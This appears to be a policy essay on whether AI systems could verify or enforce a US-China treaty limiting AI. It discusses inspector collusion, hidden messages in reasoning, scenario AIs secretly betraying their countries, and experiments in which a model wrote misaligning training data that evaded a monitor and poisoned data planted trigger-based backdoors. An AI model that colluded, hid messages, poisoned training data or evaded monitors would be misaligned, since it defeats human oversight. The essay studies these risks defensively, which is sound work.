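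Several commenters feared tyranny. One wrote that such an AI would need a credible monopoly on violence, control over access to space, oversight of all AI training, and enough surveillance to prevent surprise attacks or an overthrow. The proposal's main safeguards are narrow duties and a procedure for the major powers to jointly amend the AI's goals or retire it. It also considers dividing the power between an American and a Chinese watchman that oversee each other, or among one AI that chooses an action, another that checks it against the rules, and a third that carries it out.

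A treaty could instead leave the power to halt AI with people. MIRI, which published Cankaya's design, also drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft, developers must report large training runs to a treaty body, along with their code and data. A run can start only if both the American and Chinese inspectors on site approve it, and the body can pause it later if it finds something alarming.

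A more centralised plan would put most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites under an international organisation, which could cut off states that misused AI. To prevent the organisation from becoming tyrannical, it could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off the chips. The sites would be far from cities, so a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

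In a two-sided treaty, the equivalent rule would require both states to consent before a large run starts but let either state stop it. This protects each state from the other and from a captured treaty body. An off-switch for the enforcer is riskier, because a state that planned to cheat would switch the enforcer off first. The other state would at least notice, so it would have a warning that it would not get from a secret violation. If the AI were much more capable than its overseers, neither state could be sure that the switch would work.

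### What could have exposed Consensus-1

Consensus-1, the joint enforcer imagined by Kokotajlo and colleagues, carries out a real compromise that the AIs make with each other. In the race ending, the AIs act against the interests of both countries in making it, and in the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 acts against China's.

In the race ending, people grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery. But a loyal enforcer and a patient traitor would both have kept the peace, so those weeks were not evidence of loyalty. Inspectors could have tried to tell them apart by staging situations in which the public treaty and a hidden aim conflicted, for example by ordering Consensus-1 to accept a replacement. But they would have had to guess the hidden aim and keep a superintelligence from recognising the test.

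The best chance to catch the problem came earlier, with the AIs that designed the joint enforcer, because people in both countries already suspected their own models of misalignment. Later sceptics in the story rightly object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, the structured arguments that the systems were safe, but they can't show which assumption is false. A treaty could require that, before any model helps to design an enforcer, the other side's experts watch it face the kind of questioning that caught Agent-4 in the slowdown ending.

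Beijing's problem is different in the slowdown ending, where the Americans know about the secret bargain but can't convince the Chinese of it. China could have gathered its own evidence with a sting in which officials posed as Safer-4 and offered DeepCent-2 computing power in return for betraying the country. A model that ran the government's data-centre security might have seen through this, so the state would have needed to start with earlier, weaker versions and keep the tests outside the model's control.

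### Inspectors that take each other's side

The third premise of the argument for an enforcer is that AIs can make binding deals with each other. The better they are at this, the more easily they can also conspire. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how an AI might limit its own future choices, let another AI verify those limits, or delegate its remaining decisions to a successor. Two honest AIs could use these abilities to serve a treaty, but DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 use a successor to serve both a public treaty and a secret one.

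Collusion removes much of the benefit of having several inspectors. Suppose two AIs each miss 10 percent of violations. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of violations get past both. If there is also a 5 percent chance that they are colluding and will report nothing, the combined miss rate is about 6 percent. Adding another inspector that might join the same conspiracy hardly helps, because the rate can't fall below 5 percent.

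Overseers could make collusion harder, though not impossible, by keeping the inspectors apart, building them from different models and limiting their messages to fixed formats. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents might hide messages, such as ways to exploit a clause, in ordinary-looking reasoning, or pick up each other's biases through the text they exchange. In AI 2027, Agent-5 copies that handle classified material in sealed clusters can pass crucial secrets to the rest undetected. Inspectors with opposed interests would have more reason to report each other, which favours using one American and one Chinese system rather than two copies of a jointly agreed one. But in the same scenario, DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 cooperate despite starting with different goals, because both want to be free of human control.

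### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The enforcer solves the commitment problem because it is permanent, so the treaty still binds the rising state once that state is strong and wants to leave. In the two-year example, an enforcer that expired after the first year would not prevent the war. The declining state could still count on only 10 in the second year, so it would attack in the first year.

A permanent settlement would also make its drafters' mistakes permanent. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that an AI holding all military power would not die and would have no outside rivals, so its rule might never end. The settlement would reflect the balance of power on the day of signing. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to countries, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world between themselves and make the division permanent. The essay also predicts that small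 early agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, which would leave little time to notice an error.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China agree to share some later resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. This uncertainty makes a deal easier because each side is insuring itself against losing. But both would be signing before they knew much about the world the treaty would govern or had much experience with AI enforcers.

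An amendment procedure is a partial remedy. If changes need the consent of both sides, a state that has grown stronger can't rewrite the treaty alone, but the two can still correct a mistake that hurts them both. A mistake that favours one of them would probably stay, because that state would refuse to change it. Under the night-watchman proposal, the amendment rules would also not name the United States and China, in case neither is still an important country a century later. Consensus-1 has no amendment procedure, because its treaty overrides every later order.

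## Why a rival would believe an AI inspector

A government needs a reason to believe an AI inspector, whether the AI has power over a treaty or only reads a data centre's logs. This is premise 4 of the argument for AI inspectors, and it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without such trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

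A rival's confidence in an AI inspector depends on whether the AI can tell violations from innocent work, whether anyone has tampered with it since both sides' experts examined it, and whether it favours either side.

Competence is the easiest of these to check, because testers can hide known violations among ordinary records and count how many the AI finds. To check for tampering, they can compare the model's hash with the approved one and look for broken seals. Loyalty has no such test, because an inspector that secretly served one state could do excellent work, match its approved hash and still clear that state in the one case that mattered. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe could be in the inspector as easily as in the model it inspects. Evidence of loyalty therefore has to come from who built the AI, what data they used and whether a suspicious rival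 could repeat the work.

Washington and Beijing are still far from discussing AI inspectors. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks took place amid accusations of AI theft. Letting a rival's software read a laboratory's code would be a much bigger step than notifying that rival of an incident.

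### Who has to be convinced

Leaders can't study the inspector's code or test it for months as engineers can, so they rely on their engineers and intelligence chiefs, who may have their own reasons to want or fear the treaty. Leaders also have to satisfy legislators, as Kennedy did in 1963 when he thought the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections. Baker found that negotiators of nuclear verification were under pressure to limit partiality and appease particular stakeholders, as well as to make the checks effective.

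Allies and the public are harder to convince, because they usually have only a government's word for what its AI found. Suppose an ally of the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is cheating. Washington then announces that its AI inspector, which catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent cases, has flagged a violation. An ally that fully trusted the inspector should raise its estimate to 91 percent. But if the ally thinks there is even a 10 percent chance that Washington rigged the inspector to accuse China whatever the evidence, its estimate should be 48 percent.

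Suspicion does less damage to a verdict of "compliant" than to an accusation. If Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has rigged the inspector to clear it, a "compliant" verdict leaves a 2 percent chance that China is cheating, compared with 1 percent if Washington were sure nobody had rigged it. An inspector whose independence is in slight doubt can therefore still reassure a rival, but to be convincing, its accusations need evidence that other people can check, such as the location of a building or a particular record.

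### Four ways to supply an inspector

**Each side could bring its own AI.** Both systems would read the same records, and each government would trust its own. A cheating government that couldn't tamper with its rival's model would instead withhold files or write misleading records. Hashes would expose altered records but not withheld research plans. The inspector would also run on the inspected state's premises, where a government ready to break the treaty openly could seize the machine and study the model, so the inspecting state would probably not risk sending its best one.

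This arrangement might satisfy the two governments, but allies would learn only that one AI had found a violation and the other had not.

**The rivals could build one inspector together.** If it reported a violation, allies would know that the accused state had helped build it. As with a jointly built enforcer, each state could repeat the training and compare the weights, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to corrupt the shared data, method or software beforehand. A treacherous inspector would be less dangerous than a treacherous enforcer because it could hide violations but would not control weapons or chips.

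**A third party could supply the inspector.** *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 percent of cases, and bilateral treaties did so in 4.9 percent. The paper argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which a government needs when it asks allies to join in sanctions.

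A cheat would then have a single target, the supplier, and could bribe one of its employees, break into its network or put pressure on the country that hosts it. Both states could check the supplier's training records if the treaty gave them equal access. But the supplier might lack the skills to notice an attack. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million. A neutral body without such engineers would probably adapt an existing model, and the companies that make the most capable models are American and Chinese.

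**Outsiders could check an open inspector by rebuilding it.** If its developers published all the code and data, a university with enough chips could repeat the training and compare the weights, and others could look for flaws. This would give allies and the public the most direct reason to believe the inspector. But a cheater could also test its records against its own copy until they passed, or plant material in public data before anyone collected it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them.

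A treaty could combine private inspectors with an open one. The private ones would flag suspicious records, since a cheat couldn't practise against them, and the open one would give a verdict that anybody could reproduce. But a record written to fool the open model would get a public verdict of "compliant", so people would have to read the record and judge it themselves.

### A chip that both sides would trust

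American and Russian scientists faced a simpler version of this problem with warheads. An inspector can measure the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it holds a real warhead, but the full measurement also reveals much about the warhead's design. The scientists' solution was an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement but shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed this approach in the Trilateral Initiative.

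The country that owned the warhead feared that a chip in the device might store or transmit the secret measurement, and the inspecting country feared that a chip might turn on the green light no matter what was in the container. Over decades of arms-control talks, the two governments never agreed on a chip design that both trusted, because each suspected that the other's spies would compromise it.

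Their suspicion was reasonable. Researchers have since planted hidden functions in a chip by altering only the trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the layout, so an ordinary optical inspection would not reveal them. Others have shown that a program can corrupt data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows in certain patterns. Engineers still have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden functions.

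The two countries verified treaties without a shared chip. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. A missile is big and has a known shape, so this check required much less precision than a warhead measurement and revealed fewer secrets.

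An AI inspector would also be an information barrier, but it would be much harder to trust than a warhead detector. A detector compares a few measurements with fixed limits, and experts from both countries could read its whole program. Nobody can check an AI inspector's billions of weights by reading them. Even if the two governments agreed on a chip, they would still have to agree on the model that runs on it.

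### The Glass Perimeter

Cankaya's design for checking data centres assumes that rivals will never agree on a shared chip but can agree to physical inspections. Each side therefore uses only computers it trusts, and the two sides' electronics never touch. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides' equipment is optical fibre.

The tap that copies a data centre's traffic is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. It contains no electronics and can't alter the signal. One copy goes to the inspecting state's computer, which calculates the hashes. When either side has to send a message across the boundary, it flashes a light that a sensor on the other side reads.

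That computer may send out only a serial number and a digital signature with each hash. The signature shows which machine produced the hash, so neither side can invent a record later or deny a real one.

The computer that calculates hashes is deliberately simple so that it is easier to trust. It hashes fixed slices of the traffic because working out where one chatbot reply ends and the next begins would take more complicated hardware. More complex analysis happens in the sealed room.

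The Glass Perimeter addresses a problem that the designers of warhead detectors could not solve, because experts from both countries can examine a splitter and a light source much more thoroughly than a chip. Both sides still need guards, cameras and tamper-evident housings to ensure nobody adds a second connection. The design is at an early stage and many of its parts need extensive work, but supporters think most of that work is engineering with existing technology.

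It also doesn't show whether the model in the sealed room judges well, because each side sees only that its own model reached a particular verdict.

### Training data that passes a screen

A glass boundary does not correct an inspector that was corrupted before it reached the data centre. Two governments building an inspector together would therefore screen its training data for anything that might teach it to favour one side. A recent Anthropic experiment suggests that a determined saboteur could get past this screening.

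In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. After enough practice against the monitor, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

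The researchers call this game deliberately one-sided. They never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a treaty could easily create the same imbalance, because both governments could practise against any screen they agreed on. Each government should therefore also run its own secret screens.

Secret screens might still miss sabotage that depends on how the data is mixed. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little or no effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 lists with no German in them. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original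 model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain the result. A copy trained only on the poisoned lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, still gave no German answers. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

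The researchers' explanation is that, in the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together. Training can link the hidden trait to either, and it favours the task because the task is the more prominent feature. In ordinary conversation nobody asks for number lists, so the trait never shows. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

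L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The variable q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose 50 and 1,500 as illustrations. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76 percent. The researchers treat this as a simplified hypothesis, which doesn't explain, for instance, why a very large number of poisoned examples can sometimes work without clean ones.

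The effect was weaker when the trait was misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under an instruction to do whatever would pass. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary instruction it was only 4.5 percent, so a test without the triggering instruction would have found nothing unusual.

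This matters for an inspector that two states train on combined data. Each state might check the other's contribution by training a trial model on it alone, and the trial model could behave perfectly. The trigger might also exist without anyone planting it. If one state supplied its examples in Chinese and the other in English, the language would mark the source. A saboteur could try to make the inspector lenient towards records in one language, which would help a state that wanted to cheat. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that learn from the outputs of several specialised models, where a subject area could act as the trigger.

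The states could respond by training trial models on the full mixture and testing them on records with features typical of each side's data. They could also remove those features before mixing. When the researchers removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine. The researchers also suggest standardising templates and tags that reveal where data came from, but they haven't tested this.

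All the language-model experiments used two small open models, lightly retrained on data the researchers had constructed. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested larger models or the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The German experiment also depends on the same model writing the lists and learning from them. Such hidden transfer may be possible between different models too. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, lists a result in which it crossed between base models and survived filtering.

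The number of bad examples in a model's training data is a poor measure of the danger. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers trained models on different subsets of a harmful dataset. One 5 percent subset produced a misalignment rate of 20 percent, and another of the same size produced a rate of up to 60 percent. A treaty rule that capped the share of suspicious data would therefore offer little protection.

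### Two inspectors with the same blind spot

Two inspectors can miss the same violation without colluding, if they tend to make the same mistakes. When each misses 10 percent of violations and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss a given violation is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9.

If two inspectors each miss 10 percent of cheats and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same cheat 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. With that correlation, a cheat that gets past one inspector has a 55 percent chance of getting past the other, instead of 10 percent.

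Two AI inspectors could easily share blind spots by accident, since they might be trained on much of the same public text or built from the same open model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* lists a finding that AI monitors were up to five times more likely to approve an action when it appeared to be their own earlier work. A second copy of an inspector might therefore review the first copy's verdicts poorly.

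Governments could measure how often both inspectors miss the same violations before relying on them. If they gave both inspectors the same 200 planted violations, independent inspectors would both miss about two, and inspectors whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 11. The test would reveal shared blind spots only for the kinds of violation that the testers thought to plant, and a cheat would look for other kinds.

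Pairing an American AI inspector with a Chinese one would probably reduce the overlap in their mistakes, and would also make collusion less likely. Having a human expert read a random sample of the records would help even more, since people and AIs are likely to make different mistakes.

### When the inspectors disagree

Two honest inspectors will often disagree, usually about innocent work. Suppose each wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent workloads and misses 10 percent of violations, and their errors are independent. They check 10,000 workloads, ten of which break the treaty. Both inspectors flag the same nine or so workloads, about eight of which are violations. They disagree about roughly 200 others, only about two of which are violations. A treaty could therefore respond quickly when both inspectors flag a workload and start with a milder step, such as a request for more records, when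 only one does.

Having each state supply its own inspector works only if neither inspector is rigged. A cheating state could rig its inspector to clear it every time, so requiring both inspectors to agree on a violation would let that state block any penalty. But if either inspector could trigger penalties alone, a state could use its own to harass its rival with false accusations.

An accusation should therefore have no consequences until someone has examined the record behind it. The hash fixes the record's contents, so neither government can fabricate or alter them later. The treaty might then let a third party's computer in the sealed room judge how serious the apparent violation is, or let a team of people study the data on site. These inquiries wouldn't always settle whether a vague rule covered the research, but the two governments would be arguing about the same record.

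In AI 2027, the Americans made an accusation about a model that China wouldn't let them examine, so the two governments had no such document to argue about.

### Findings that officials explain away

Even if an AI inspector is right and its own government believes it, no one may act on its findings. A critic of AI 2040 argues that this is the plan's weakest point, because people ultimately decide what the evidence from every instrument means. The scenario's own appendix on how the plan might fail includes cases in which the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warnings away. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials underestimate the risks of systems they want to approve, and a leader decides to race ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

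AI 2040's defenders could reply that the plan relies on incentives instead of good character. Each side can destroy the other's computing power, so neither would gain by cheating. But the threat deters cheating only if the other side is willing to conclude that it has seen cheating. A government might prefer not to, since an accusation could end a treaty that it had staked its reputation on, or start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

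In the deterrence condition, p should therefore be the chance that the other side both detects a violation and acts on it. If an inspector catches 90 percent of violations but its government acts on only half of the findings, p is 45 percent. With a gain of 10 for undetected cheating and a loss of 5 for getting caught, deterrence requires p above 67 percent, so this inspector would not deter cheating.

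Some past treaties gave members the right to demand a special inspection of a suspected violator, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that anomalies in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. An AI inspector could serve as the trigger. For instance, both states could agree that any flag it raises above a certain confidence level will lead to a visit within a week.

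Automatic visits would bring back the problem of false alarms, and officials could still play down what the visitors found. The critic proposes a published standard of conduct for the people who interpret the evidence, including a commitment to be truthful even when it is against their interests. This might embarrass an official who hid a finding, but it would do little about one who sincerely believed a convenient explanation. Giving the finding to both governments and a neutral body at the same time would probably help more, because neither government could then suppress it alone.

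### What both countries might accept

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) do not endorse any particular arrangement in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the most recent joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, which the Safe AI Forum published in November. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. They also want the two countries to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and to develop verification methods through research that both sides trust.

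Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Researchers from both countries agree on this modest position. The concrete claims they have in mind seem to suit an AI that looks for records contradicting a specific declaration much better than one that judges vague rules.

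MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would rely on keeping track of AI chips, which people can count. Governments have to believe fewer of an AI's judgements when they can verify more of a treaty by counting.

Supporters of AI inspectors can also reply that they need only be better than the alternative. AI 2040 similarly asks critics to compare its plan with what would really happen without it. Here the alternative might be satellites and spies alone. Suppose these catch 40 percent of violations, and the payoffs again mean that deterrence requires catching more than 67 percent. Suppose also that an AI inspector would catch 70 percent of violations if it were honest and none if it were corrupt. If the inspecting state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the inspector is honest, and its errors are independent of the satellites' and spies',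 the combined chance of detection is about 74 percent. Any chance of honesty above about 64 percent would be enough. By this reasoning, governments could benefit from an inspector they seriously doubted.

The calculation is flawed, however, because a state that had corrupted the inspector would know it. That state would face only the 40 percent chance of detection by satellites and spies, and would cheat. The 74 percent figure describes the inspecting state's uncertainty, and a rival would be deterred by it only if it were equally unsure whether the inspector works. The inspecting state therefore shouldn't use its AI inspector as a reason to cut back on satellites and spies. It should also concentrate its checks on whether the rival could have corrupted the AI, because a flaw that neither state has found would do less damage to deterrence.

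The nuclear powers gained confidence in their inspections gradually. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Governments could come to trust AI inspectors in the same way, starting with declarations that people can also check by hand. Both sides could compare the AI's findings with those of their own experts.

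## Whether AI inspectors would be ready in time

Confidence that grows slowly, as it did between the nuclear powers, needs time to grow. The last premise of the argument for AI inspectors is that the others will hold before the world needs limits on AI. Whether that is true depends on four dates:

- when the world needs the limits
- when an AI is good enough to inspect
- when both governments have tested that AI enough to believe it
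- when the equipment it relies on is in place in both countries' data centres

A forecast that AI will soon be able to audit a laboratory does not include the time needed to test and install the system. Both steps depend on engineers, diplomats and building contractors, who may not work much faster as AI improves.

### Eighteen months late

Suppose an AI becomes good enough to inspect in mid-2027. American and Chinese experts test it together for a year. Engineers then spend another year installing network taps, sealed rooms and guarded links at data centres in both countries, and the inspector starts work in mid-2029. If the world needs the limits at the start of 2028, the inspector is about eighteen months late, even though the AI was good enough six months before the limits were needed.

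The delay L follows from three lengths of time:

L = T + S − g.

The inspector's delay is T + S − g, where T is the time for testing, S is the time for installation, and g is the head start, the time between the AI becoming capable and the world needing the limits. Here the delay is 12 + 12 − 6 = 18 months. For the inspector to be ready on time, the AI would have had to be capable by January 2026.

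The governments could install the equipment while their experts were still testing the inspector. The delay would then fall to six months, the length of the longer job. They would risk building around an inspector that one of them later rejects, but not all of the work would be wasted, because taps and sealed rooms can also be used for checks that need no AI.

The example is probably too optimistic about the equipment, though. Astral Codex Ten's figure of one or two years for the monitoring technology in AI 2040 covers development but not installation in data centres. If development began in January 2027 and installation took a further year, the equipment would be in place between January 2029 and January 2030, one to two years late however good the AI was. Installing early versions while engineers finished the later ones would reduce the delay.

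An estimate of one or two years doesn't look pessimistic given the progress so far. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, dates the field to a 2020 paper that came out a month before the language model GPT-3. More than six years later, Amodo is working on a pilot that checks a model's work by rerunning it on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A government in a hurry could put far more money and people into this, but it would be starting from about that point.

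Joint testing has also been slow in the past. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They were learning to check the limits of a treaty that was signed in 1974 and came into force only in 1990. Politics accounts for much of that delay, but it would also account for much of the testing year in the example.

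### A forecast that moved by a year

The date when the world will need the limits is the hardest to pin down. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027 and AI 2040, updates its forecasts of AI progress every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

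Another of the team's milestones is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Kokotajlo's median therefore moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

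If a treaty is meant to stop AIs from improving AIs without human help, it has to be in force before AIs can do that. If they can by mid-2027, the inspector in the example has no head start, so it is two years late. The treaty in AI 2040, which the same team published in July, begins in 2029.

Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Forecasts that have changed this quickly could also change back. If AI progress were slow enough to extend the head start beyond two years, the inspector would be ready in time even if testing and installation were done one after the other. A government can't know in advance whether progress will be that slow, and the equipment takes just as long to build either way.

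The main evidence behind the November forecast is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the pace in AI 2027.

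The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

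### The window

Faster progress brings both a capable inspector and the danger sooner, and it shortens the time between them. AI 2040's reviewer expected a modest window between AI able to enforce a slowdown and AI too advanced for one. If that window would have lasted 12 months at the old pace, it would last six months at twice that pace, about 11 months at METR's lowest estimate of the speedup, and about four months at its highest. All of these are too short for a year of joint testing.

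Governments could use such a short window only if they had done most of the work before it opened. They could practise on weaker AIs, agree on the test questions and the rules for disputes, and build the sealed rooms. When a capable model appeared, they would have to test only what was new about it. If that took three months and the equipment was already in place, the inspector in the example would be ready about three months before the limits were needed. But equipment that takes a year to install would have had to be under construction by autumn 2026.

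The reviewer also noted that the more advanced AI is when a slowdown starts, the better it can enforce the slowdown. A leader who doubts today's AI inspectors can always use this as a reason to wait for next year's, but each year of waiting leaves less time to act.

### An inspector as dangerous as what it inspects

Even with better preparation, the argument for AI inspectors may be circular. To judge whether a piece of AI research breaks a treaty, an inspector has to understand it nearly as well as whoever did it. An AI that understands frontier research that well can probably do some of it, and AI that can do AI research is what the treaty exists to restrict. So either no AI is good enough to inspect yet, or the inspector is one of the systems the treaty should restrict.

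A cap on capability makes this worse, because it applies to inspectors too. If both countries agreed to build nothing better than their current models, an honest country's inspectors would stay at that level, while a cheating country's secret model would be above it and could help plan how to hide itself. OpenBrain has a similar problem in the race ending of AI 2027, where a model several generations older than Agent-5 does most of the monitoring of it.

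One reply is that checking is often easier than building. In the colouring puzzle that Shumailov and colleagues gave their model, checking a proposed colouring of 25 points means looking at no more than 300 pairs, while finding a valid one by brute force could mean trying 3^25 colourings, about 850 billion. Similarly, a referee can find a mistake in a proof she could not have written.

A weaker AI can check a stronger one when it is given an answer to check. A cheating government hides its violation, so the inspector has to search for it, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some searches are hopeless. A treaty can make the inspector's work easier by requiring the inspected state to explain every large training run in writing, with records that match their hashes, and by counting any unexplained run as a breach. The inspector then only has to find a gap or contradiction in the state's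 account. I expect a weaker AI could do that against a stronger one fairly often, though not when the stronger one has had months to make the account consistent.

Many inspection tasks also don't need a dangerous AI. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects hidden training from a chip's physical behaviour and can do nothing else. An AI that searches satellite images for cooling towers is equally harmless. A cap on general capability wouldn't restrict either. But narrow tools can't apply vague rules about research, where an AI inspector would be most useful.

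How well inspection works also depends on how high the treaty caps AI capability. In AI 2040, the pause comes at roughly the level of the best human experts, so both countries would have expert-level inspectors in enormous numbers. A much lower cap would leave weaker inspectors, but a cheating country would need more progress before its secret model gave it a decisive advantage, so inspectors would have longer to notice. A cap just below the dangerous level is the awkward case, where a small violation would be enough to reach that level and the inspectors would be only slightly less capable than the model they were looking for.

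Governments could exempt AI inspectors from the treaty's cap and keep them in sealed rooms. This seems like a bad tradeoff, because each state would be allowed to build the kind of model the treaty forbids, and someone would then have to inspect the AI inspectors too.

A better answer is to start with weaker methods and improve them. Taps and hashes can preserve a record of what a data centre did in 2028 for an AI from 2030 to reread. This requires installing the recording equipment before the AI is ready, the reverse of the order in the worked example. The methods also have to improve quickly. In Gan's model, a cheat catches up faster the longer a pause has lasted, so inspectors who don't improve fall behind.

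### Inspection by people

The late arrival of AI inspectors matters much less if premise 2 is false and people with existing instruments can catch enough cheating without exposing too many secrets. In their 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies on chip tracking and on human inspectors who approve large training runs.

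In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, make the boldest proposal. Under "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the laboratories and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so giving inspectors access might take little more than read-only accounts.

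With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips. They could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research into stronger models. They could limit how long AI agents work without a person involved, and stop AIs from launching training runs or approving releases. They could also measure how much a model improves in the later stages of its training, and forbid the training environments that produce the gains.

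Whole-lab inspection does well against the four dates. People can do the job now, each government already has some faith in its own inspectors, and most of the equipment exists, so only the agreement is missing.

People also don't have to read everything. If each record takes a person an hour, 19 people could do the 3,000 random checks in the earlier sampling example in a month. This assumes that an expert can recognise a violation on sight, which a government could prevent by splitting forbidden work into innocent-looking pieces. Such experts are also expensive, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues found when they compared the pay of inspectors and AI engineers.

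The volume of records will grow as laboratories hand more work to AIs. If 10,000 agents each wrote 50,000 words a day, they would produce 500 million words, and 5,000 people would each have to read 100,000 words a day to keep up. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for possible violations. AI would then be part of the inspection again, as an assistant, which raises the question of who controls it. A company's own agents could leave out whatever their owner wanted to hide, and an outside model with access to everything would pose the risk that Cankaya's sealed room is meant to contain.

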